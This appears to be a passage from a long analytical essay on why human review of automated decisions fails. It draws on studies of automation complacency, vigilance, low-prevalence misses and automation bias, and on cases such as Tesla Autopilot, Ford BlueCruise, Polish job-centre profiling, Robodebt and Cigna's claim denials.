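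Another of the 18 experiments, which Wickens describes in more detail, provides better support. It involves a machine that goes wrong but keeps running. Participants steered a simulated robotic arm past hazards, using three camera views. Some steered by hand, some had an orange line on the screen showing the best path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked perfectly during practice and the first six trials. On the seventh, the line led into a table because somebody had supplied the wrong coordinates, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed.

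The autopilot gave the best results when the coordinates were right and the worst when they were wrong. The line alone gave better results than manual control in the normal trials and did little harm when it was wrong. People who followed the line still had to move the arm themselves, so they had a reason to watch where it was going.

If this carries over to claims, the assisting office should catch more of its software's errors than the recommending office, even with the same staff, the same three minutes and the same ratio. But the meta-analysis found no ideal middle setting, because each step towards more automation seemed to both improve routine work and increase the risk when the automation failed. An office that moves the choice back to its handlers should therefore expect to lose some of the speed it gained from automation.

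### The dispute over expert workers

Most of the people in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that these four show little of the predicted pattern. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation.

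Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that degrees of automation describe real workplaces. They cite the American working group on flight automation, which found that several airlines had first defined a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots. The airlines dropped it because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and flight computer in ways that don't fit a hierarchy.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) presents the most direct challenge to the lumberjack effect. It describes an experiment with eight licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. The crews worked through procedures for a pressure relief system using software with four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. In every scenario one valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another to compensate. With more automation,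 the crews handled the stuck valve no worse, and their situation awareness rose.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, for five reasons. The software was still working when the valve failed, and software that helps people manage faults might well improve how they manage a faulty valve. The awareness measure was based on operators' judgments of how important various readings were, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. Finally, the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure.

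Endsley joined the dispute in 2024 and accepted all of these objections except the one about the stuck valve, a failure Endsley considered representative of many real automation failures. Endsley added that crews who had already encountered one stuck valve would hardly be surprised by the next. The awareness questions also came at the end of each scenario, when the crews might have already worked out what had happened. Of the earlier experiments that found no effect, one had six participants and another had three per condition. Endsley also cited a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% of which involved people who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness.

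Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the stuck valve was still a difficult problem, since crews varied widely in whether and when they solved it. They had also added data from two more scenarios, calculated that this gave them ample statistical power, and still found no effect on response times or task performance. They thought operators' ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with the software. They had complained earlier that Wickens and colleagues held them to a stricter standard for measuring awareness than the meta-analysis had met.

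Skraaning and Jamieson make the stronger argument about sample size, but the objection to the measure of awareness still seems right. A claims reviewer may know that a policy's start date matters without having noticed that this policy started on 1 March. Their experiment also leaves out the failure that matters most to an office. When the valve stuck, the software couldn't move to the next step, so the crew had a sign that something was wrong. The claims software gives no such sign when it applies the new storm rule, because it keeps refusing claims without interruption.

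The list of accidents shows that experts sometimes lose track of automation, which nobody in the dispute denies. But because it leaves out the flights on which they kept track, it can't show whether they lose track more often as the degree of automation rises.

Wickens reports an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used software that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of faultless advice, the software recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft too close to another. Participants dealt with conflicts much less successfully on that first failure. Performance fell far less among the half who had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes, and they also answered questions about the traffic more accurately.

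Experience evidently didn't protect these participants from a plausible wrong recommendation. But the experiment didn't compare degrees of automation, so it doesn't show whether experts would have done better with software that analysed the traffic and left the choice to them. The result suggests that the recommending office could keep its recommendations and still reduce its losses by putting the policy dates and the invoice beside the word "pay".

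### Hands on the wheel

Partial driving automation puts ordinary drivers in much the same position as the reviewers in the deciding office. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, and the driver has to watch the road and step in when necessary. Manufacturers can't observe attention directly, so they need a substitute that the car can measure. Tesla's Autopilot relied heavily on whether the driver's hands were applying force to the steering wheel.

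The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021 after cars using it hit stationary emergency vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the agency widened the inquiry partly to find out whether Autopilot was undermining the driver's supervision.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the car struck something in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before the crash. It was at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 in which it was ten seconds or more. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or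 not at all.

These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. Investigators concluded that Autopilot's warnings didn't adequately keep drivers' attention on the road, and that Tesla had combined a weak check on engagement with automation that drivers could use very freely. The sample includes only crashes, so it can't show what share of all Autopilot users were inattentive, and drivers without automation also hit things they should have seen. The crashes are still good evidence that a driver could satisfy the check without watching the road.

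Tesla's steering wheel caused another problem. In most of the competing systems, a driver could adjust the steering and the car would then resume its assistance. In a Tesla, the wheel resisted, and a firm enough turn switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on. In its detailed analysis, NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently done this without realising it. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. Like the pilots who misread their mode display, these drivers thought the machine was still doing something it had stopped doing. The design also discouraged drivers from helping to steer, and that kind of active involvement seems to preserve awareness.

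Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023. According to the recall notice, quoted by the driver-assistance site Advanced Driving Hub, the cars would get extra controls and alerts to encourage drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and their attention on the road. Tesla added these through a software update, which 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had received by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

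That percentage has the same weakness as a review ratio, because it counts cars that received the remedy, not drivers who now pay attention. The regulator had already opened a second inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and notes that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Manufacturers of hands-free systems can't use contact with the wheel as their measure of attention, so they point a camera at the driver. Ford's BlueCruise uses one to monitor the direction of the driver's head and eyes. This is a better substitute, since a driver who is looking at the road can at least see a stopped car.

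It did not prevent two fatal crashes in early 2024, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Three people died, and neither driver tried to brake, according to the trade outlet CBT News. Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that the San Antonio driver had been looking at the car's central screen just before the impact. The NTSB included alcohol impairment in the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash.

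The NTSB (2026) concluded in March that overreliance on the automation had contributed to both crashes, and called for standard performance requirements for such systems. According to CBT News, it also found that Ford's monitoring didn't deal effectively with distraction, and that both crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation than the one in San Antonio, because a drunk driver may fail to brake in any car. But it also shows a limit of the camera, since a person can face the road and be in no condition to respond to it.

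Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to the television station KVIA. That doesn't answer the Board's criticism that working equipment had failed to keep drivers attentive.

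## Complacency, vigilance and rare errors

A reviewer can open a file, read it and still approve a wrong decision. The reviewer may have been complacent and checked too little, or may have lost attention after hours of similar files, which is the vigilance decrement. Wrong decisions may also be so rare that the reviewer now needs unusually strong evidence before calling anything wrong, which is a large part of the prevalence effect. An office's records look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. For example, a break may help a tired reviewer, but it doesn't make errors more common.

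### Checking less

Complacency means checking automation less than its reliability warrants. The definition used by the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of pilots' incident reports, refers to an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's 2019 review of research on complacency). Because the assumption must be unjustified, somebody who has good reason to check a system lightly is not complacent.

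Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated plane on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine caught either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching what it missed than people with the variable one.

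When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They could evidently see the failures, but missed them when they also had to manage steering and fuel. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Jones and Endsley examined 143 real incidents from the reporting system, and according to Gawron the most common reason crews failed to monitor something was that another task had distracted them.

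A claims reviewer who also answers customers' calls is therefore in much the same position as the people who had to steer. A reviewer with no other duties may be less prone to complacency, although the parts of a long file can also compete for attention.

Some people also seem more prone to complacency than others. Gawron describes an experiment in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their trust in everyday machines, such as cash machines. Those who scored above the median were worse at monitoring an automated system and tended to be more easily bored (a correlation of about 0.6). Two 40-minute sessions with students are too little evidence for an office to choose its reviewers this way, but the link with boredom suggests that the dullness of the work may matter as well as the reviewer's opinion of the software.

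### Attention that fades

The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated the vigilance decrement in the 1940s. People watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour. Too much trust in a machine can't explain this, because no machine was doing the job for them.

In tasks like Mackworth's, the signal disappears quickly, whereas a claim stays on the screen until the reviewer closes it. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and cancer screening, where the image remains until the radiologist moves on. The classic results therefore apply better to a driver watching the road or a supervisor monitoring a live dashboard than to someone working through files.

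Reviewers still get tired. An office could look for the vigilance decrement by comparing how many errors the same people catch at nine in the morning and at four in the afternoon. This comparison could miss complacency, which could be just as bad in the first file of the day.

### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

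The effect also occurs in experts. Wolfe describes a study that used 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer. Radiologists read them as a set, and the researchers also mixed the same 100 cases into a hospital's normal work over many months. Cancer is rare in normal screening, which finds perhaps three or four cases per 1,000 women. In the normal work, the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than double their miss rate on the set, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. The images were the same, so harder cases can't explain the difference, but some of it may have come from radiologists trying harder on the set, which was obviously a test. Wolfe thinks rarity could account for perhaps half of the errors in breast cancer screening.

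People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target if they rarely see it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% for 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rare items, so expectation alone may not explain the gap.

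This makes the claims office's 3% error rate a little misleading. Its 300 wrong decisions include many kinds of mistake. An invoice that predates the policy, for example, may turn up in only one claim in 1,000, so a reviewer looking for that mistake would encounter it in far fewer than 3% of claims.

People looking for one thing can also miss another. When Wolfe and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into a stack of chest scans, only four of 24 radiologists searching for lung nodules reported it. Experiments have also found that people who spot one target in an image become less likely to report a second. For the same reason, a reviewer who has just corrected the date on a claim may miss the wrong amount two lines down.

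### How the threshold moves

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell wrong decisions from correct ones and the amount of evidence that person needs before calling a decision wrong. The prevalence effect is mainly a change in the amount of evidence needed.

Suppose that each claim gives the reviewer a certain level of suspicion, which we can put on a scale. Correct decisions average 0 and wrong ones average 2, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two groups overlap, because some correct decisions look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer challenges any decision whose suspicion is above a threshold T. If a missed error and a false override are equally bad, the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes is

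T = d/2 + (1/d) × ln((1 − p)/p)

where d is the distance between the averages (here 2), p is the share of decisions that are wrong and ln is the natural logarithm. When p is 50%, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold lies halfway between the averages. As errors become rarer, it rises.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Best threshold | Detection rate | Correct decisions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
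| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 3% | 2.7 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, since the averages are always 2 apart. The detection rate still drops from 84% to 10%, because an odd-looking claim is more likely to be correct when nearly all claims are.

In this model, a reviewer is right to raise the threshold as errors become rarer. If a reviewer used to a 3% error rate kept the threshold at 2.7 after the rate fell to 1%, they would correct 23 of the 100 errors in 10,000 claims but wrongly override about 31 correct decisions, doing more harm than good. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false override, the best threshold is lower and the reviewer catches more errors. Even then, the detection rate falls from 66% when 3% of decisions are wrong to 44% when 1% are.

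People's thresholds do move in this direction. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a search for rare targets and one in which about half the images contained a target. On average, people's thresholds were about 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from everything else didn't change significantly. Thresholds shifted more when the gap in prevalence was bigger, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

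The average is probably too high, and the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when disappointing results stay unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, they mostly learn that "nothing there" was correct. Reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback, so Caruso and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem in many workplaces. In some experiments where people sorted items one at a time without feedback, the effect reversed, and people stretched a category to include borderline items as it became rarer. A reviewer who did this would start to challenge decisions that are merely unusual, and would wrongly override more decisions.

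In experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, however, withholding feedback removed the shift but didn't reliably reverse it. And the radiologists who missed 30% of cancers were doing their normal work, in which, Wolfe notes, they get partial feedback at best. Office reviewers therefore probably also miss more errors as errors become rarer, but it's hard to say by how much.

The effect is also hard to correct, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls it particularly stubborn. Wolfe reports that most remedies tried in the laboratory failed, although a short burst of practice with common targets and full feedback seemed to help afterwards. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. Such feedback lowers the threshold for reporting cancer without improving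 people's ability to recognise it.

### Following wrong advice

In most of these search experiments, people had to find the target on their own. A claims reviewer also sees the software's conclusion, and a wrong conclusion can make the review less accurate than if the software had given none.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied airline cockpits, named this problem automation bias in the 1990s. People with this bias follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence themselves, and so repeat the automation's errors. Mosier and Skitka distinguished omission errors, in which a person fails to act because there was no automated warning, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong automated instruction despite evidence against it. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, when the other instruments look normal, makes a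 commission error. In the claims office, paying for the burst pipe because the software didn't flag the claim is an omission error, and refusing a valid storm claim because the software recommended refusal is a commission error.

Mammography has provided some of the clearest recent tests. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

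| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Comparing these results with those for correct suggestions somewhat overstates the harm, because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. Without any suggestion, they might have scored somewhere in between. The AI was also fictitious, and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong, so the results don't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

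A later eye-tracking study suggests how wrong advice has this effect. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article in the radiology trade outlet AuntMinnie about research published in *Radiology*, reports that the median reader's cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. In those cases, the radiologists looked at the image less often and for less time. Automation bias therefore worked at least partly through complacency, which supports Parasuraman and Manzey's view that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

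Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against false all-clears. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both times. An expert can check the spot marked by a false alarm and dismiss it, but after a false all-clear the expert has the whole image to search and an apparent reason not to bother. With nine readers and 20 cases, this is only a plausible explanation. It is relevant to claims because software that wrongly recommends payment gives the reviewer nothing in particular to check.

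### When the AI stops working

In all these studies the AI was right at least some of the time. In a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers cut from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises the results.

The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% in the last block. The AI was wrong every time in that block, so the physicians correctly rejected its answer in about 58% of cases on average. The AI may not be responsible for the whole drop, because the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that block, which may have made the cases harder.

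Far fewer physicians realised that the system had changed. Only six (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly. Many physicians must therefore have repeatedly rejected wrong answers without concluding that the AI had deteriorated. They had some case awareness but little system awareness, like the claims reviewers who each corrected six wrongful storm refusals without suspecting a new rule.

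Gawron describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Participants could choose whether to automate part of a task, and a third of the pilots kept using the automation throughout a period when it was failing. Vinas, Blanco and Matute likewise report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

One obvious remedy, judgement-first review, didn't help in the heart-sound trial. In this method, people reach their own conclusion before they see the machine's. In the final block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so the gap may be partly chance, and one trial can't show that judging first is harmful, but the result is a reason not to assume that the method works. People can still abandon their first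 judgement when a machine disagrees, and that judgement may be wrong if the evidence behind it is poor.

Neely acknowledges that the trial has other limits. It tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and most real failures are less abrupt. The last limit probably makes the result more worrying, since a gradual decline should be harder to notice than a collapse. Neely also doubts that a claims assessor who approves an agent's output 50 times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. This doubt is reasonable but untested. An assessor might know the software better than the physicians knew their AI, and would have longer to notice that something had changed.

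### Is it wrong to check less?

The psychologist Neville Moray argued in the early 2000s that researchers were too quick to diagnose complacency. Someone who has to monitor several things can't watch them all constantly, and should look least often at those that rarely go wrong. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, so missing one doesn't prove complacency. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should have looked and find that they looked less often.

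Suppose that a reviewer at the claims office takes one minute to compare the invoice with the policy, which costs about 67 cents at $40 an hour, and that an error of this kind costs $200. If five claims in 1,000 contain such an error, each comparison saves an average of $1 and is worth making. If the supplier improves the software and the rate falls to one in 1,000, the average saving drops to 20 cents. Checking all 10,000 claims would then cost about $6,700 a month to prevent $2,000 of losses. A reviewer who stops comparing dates at that point makes the right choice, even though they will miss every one of these errors.

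Moray's argument is correct but limited, and it weakens some of the evidence for complacency. A routine that has been changing every ten minutes deserves closer watching, so the 1993 result could reflect sensible behaviour. That explanation works less well for the sessions in which the routine was constantly poor, because a sensible monitor should have watched it closely. If people missed many failures in those sessions too, as the overall comparison suggests, they were probably checking too little.

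Reviewers in an office also lack the information needed for the calculation. They learn about errors mainly by finding them, so a reviewer who checks less finds fewer and may conclude that the software has improved. The calculation also assumes a stable error rate. A reviewer who sensibly stopped comparing dates in March cannot know that a software update in April made the comparison worthwhile again, unless someone says so or keeps checking a few claims thoroughly.

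Skipping a check also saves the reviewer only a minute, but it may cost a customer the price of a new roof. It can be rational for a reviewer with a daily target, yet quite wrong for the office and worse for the customer.

The review ratio is still a poor measure of oversight, because an office that looks at every claim reports 100% whether or not it makes sense to give most of them only a glance. If it doesn't, the glances are a failure of oversight. Otherwise, the office could let those claims through without review, report a lower ratio and use the time elsewhere.

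### Better software, weaker review

Suppose the claims office reviews every decision, and its reviewers behave like the one in the signal detection table. When 3% of decisions are wrong, they catch 69 of the 300 errors and wrongly overturn about 30 correct decisions, for a net gain of 39. The supplier then improves the software, and the error rate falls to 1%. Once the reviewers have adjusted to the lower rate, they catch about 10 of the 100 errors and wrongly overturn about five correct decisions, so the same 500 hours of review now produce a net gain of five.

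Customers are still better off, because the number of errors that slip through has fallen from 231 to 90. The model is based on reviewers looking as carefully as before, so complacency could lower the detection rate further. The rule of three also becomes much less informative, because if reviewers detect 10% of errors, finding none in a random sample of 300 claims is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

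The greater danger comes when the software gets worse again. If a faulty update pushes the error rate back up to 3%, reviewers who are used to 1% will at first catch only about 29 of the 300 errors, compared with 69 before the improvement. Judging by the heart-sound trial, many may not notice the change. The office's review ratio would be 100% before the improvement, after it and after the faulty update.

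## Override rates and review times in office records

Besides its review ratio, an organisation can usually report two measures from its case-management software. The override rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change, and the review time is how long they spend on each case. Both are easy to collect and reflect what reviewers do more closely than the review ratio does. But a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same override rate, and often the same review time.

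### One rate, three offices

Reviewers change wrong decisions that they recognise as wrong, and correct decisions that they mistake for wrong ones. The override rate therefore has two parts:

override rate = error rate × detection rate + share of correct decisions × false override rate

The error rate here is the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, and the formula holds only if reviewers change every decision they believe is wrong. If the claims office spends three minutes reviewing each of its 10,000 claims, its override rate is 3% × 30% + 97% × 1%, or about 1.9%. Slightly more than half of those changes turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

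The override rate depends on three unknown quantities, which can't be worked out from the rate alone. Each of the offices below reviews 10,000 decisions and changes 100 of them.

| | Alert office | Inattentive office | Meddling office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that are wrong | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| False override rate | 0% | 0% | about 1% |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
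| Wrong decisions left after review | 0 | 900 | 200 |

The 1% override rate does not establish that the software is right 99% of the time, as a supplier could claim, or that the reviewers approve almost anything, as a critic could claim. The EDPS describes a tool called HART, which Durham Constabulary in England adopted in 2017 to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers frequently followed its recommendations, which the EDPS treats as a classic case of automation bias. The officers may well have deferred to the tool, but they would also have agreed with it often if they had judged each case themselves and the tool was usually right.

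A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. If the claims office's reviewers became more suspicious and detected 50% of errors, as in the earlier example, the override rate would rise from 1.9% to 5%. The reviewers would look much more independent of the software, but the office would end the month with about 500 wrong decisions, compared with 300 if nobody had reviewed anything.

Changes over time are ambiguous too. In the signal detection example, better software cut the number of overrides from about 99 a month to 15, but reviewers who had stopped reading the files could produce the same drop. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, cites a study called *Habituation at the Gate*, which covered more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As people spent longer using the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they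 commented 22% less. The post interprets this as a trend towards rubber-stamping, which is plausible, but code that had improved would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

### What would tell them apart

To distinguish the three offices, someone has to check the reviewers' work. An experienced handler could re-examine the 100 decisions that reviewers changed and a random sample of 300 that they left unchanged, with the whole file and plenty of time, and without knowing what the reviewer had concluded. At fifteen minutes a case, this would take 100 hours.

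The handler should find no errors among the 300 accepted decisions in the alert office, about 27 in the inattentive office and about three in the meddling office. The re-examined overrides would all be right in the alert and inattentive offices, and all wrong in the meddling one. If o is the override rate, c the share of overrides that were right and m the share of accepted decisions that were wrong, then

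detection rate = oc ÷ (oc + (1 − o)m)

For the inattentive office, this gives 1% ÷ (1% + 99% × 9.1%), or 10%.

An office with a good estimate of its error rate can calculate an upper limit on its detection rate without re-examining the overrides. Even if every override is right, the detection rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. With an error rate of 3% and an override rate of 0.3%, reviewers are correcting at most a tenth of the errors.

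The individual overrides are often more useful than the override rate. In the storm-damage example, 20 reviewers each saw about six wrongful refusals and could easily have thought them unrelated. If they had corrected every one, a list of the month's overrides sorted by reason would have shown 120 storm refusals grouped together. Even if they had caught only 30%, the list would have shown 36, which should stand out if reviewers seldom overturn storm refusals. The office's overall override rate, however, would have risen by less than half a percentage point. Reading the list can therefore give somebody system awareness that they probably couldn't get from the rate alone.

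### Half the counsellors, one profile in 170

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could get. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a simple scoring system in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* The questionnaire had 24 questions, each scored from 0 to 8 points. People with more than 22 points, up to 59, went into the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of help. People with more than 59 went into the third and in practice got very little.

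Job centre counsellors could change the profile the computer assigned. Labour ministry statistics cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* show that 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, but that they had changed only 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 170. The ministry could truthfully have told the public either that about half of its counsellors had overruled the computer or that counsellors almost never overruled it.

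The software gave counsellors reasons not to change a profile. They had to type a justification for any change, which the ministry could inspect, and a message highlighted in green reminded them that the system recorded every change. According to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, staff also mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

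These reasons affect what counsellors do about a profile they think is wrong. The override formula therefore needs another factor, the share of recognised errors that people change. This factor also appears in the formula for errors corrected. A counsellor who sees that a profile is wrong but leaves it alone has case awareness but lacks agency. In the job centre's records, that counsellor looks the same as one who noticed nothing.

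Nobody has published an error rate for the profiles, but there are good reasons to doubt that 99.4% of them were right. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that Poland's Supreme Audit Office found problems in most of the job centres it inspected. Unemployed people misunderstood some of the questions, which could have put them in the wrong profile. In a 2016 survey of 327 job centres, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct support better. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, examined the algorithm and found that it did not meet basic methodological standards. Counsellors corrected at most 12% of the errors if 5% of the profiles were wrong, and at most 58% if 1% were wrong.

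The override rate also misses much of the influence that counsellors had. They entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions, and the ministry advised them not to show people the list of possible answers. Homelessness, for example, was not among the 22 options for what made it hard to find work, so some counsellors chose a substitute, such as "too much competition". Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors who steered the answers towards the result they wanted had no need to override it afterwards.

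*How Context Matters*, a study of the same Polish system, argues that researchers have focused on the limits of people's thinking and neglected the policies, organisations, professional norms and technology around them. All of these affect the override rate. If the ministry had removed the green warning and the box for a justification, counsellors would probably have changed more profiles without understanding the software any better.

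Few errors were found in other ways, because unemployed people had no right of appeal. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal criticised the lack of a legal framework for requesting a different profile. It ruled in June 2018 that parts of the scheme were unconstitutional, and job centres stopped profiling a year later.

### When the reviewers' rule is wrong

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff could follow their instructions and still confirm a debt that did not exist. The welfare agency compared the income that benefit recipients had declared each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. Before the scheme began in 2015, compliance officers generally looked into discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for pay records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the new process largely removed this check. Recipients had to explain the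 discrepancy instead, often by finding payslips that were several years old. If they didn't, the agency averaged their annual income over the year and treated the result as what they had earned each fortnight.

A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose the job, and correctly declare no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging the year's income gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have hidden A$13,000. An officer who checked the arithmetic would find nothing to override. The staff also had targets to meet, which gave them little reason to question the method.

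The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The government had already agreed in 2020 to refund about 470,000 debts. Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar shortcut, averaging quarterly wages in many of the fraud findings it later reversed.

Reviewers catch almost none of this kind of mistake however carefully they work, so it adds almost nothing to the override rate. Re-examining a sample would not help either if the second person applied the same rule. The experienced handler in the claims office has to check decisions against evidence such as payslips or plumbers' invoices, as well as against the procedure.

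### How long a review takes

Review time is most informative when it is very short. If it takes a minute to compare the date on an invoice with the start of a policy, a reviewer who closed the file after 20 seconds did not compare them properly. The Polish interviews were nearly too short for their task. In December 2014 they took 5.2 minutes on average, which left about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions counsellors had to fill in. The following year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reasonably suspect that counsellors didn't ask some of the questions.

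A long review time is much weaker evidence. The software may count a file as under review while the reviewer is on the phone. Someone who doesn't understand a claim may spend longer on it than an expert who sees the problem at once. People can also look at the right information without taking it in, as did the pilots who looked at the wrong mode.

Average review times are also ambiguous. Reviewers who spend three minutes on every claim have the same average as reviewers who spend 20 seconds on each of nine claims and 27 minutes on the tenth. The uneven approach may be excellent if reviewers can tell which claims need the time, but very poor if they are only choosing the longest files. To distinguish these cases, a manager would need the full spread of times, a record of which documents reviewers opened and, most importantly, a measure of how many errors they found.

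The best-known case of very short reviews involves the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation into PxDx, a process that compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair isn't on Cigna's list, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors for denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used this process to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

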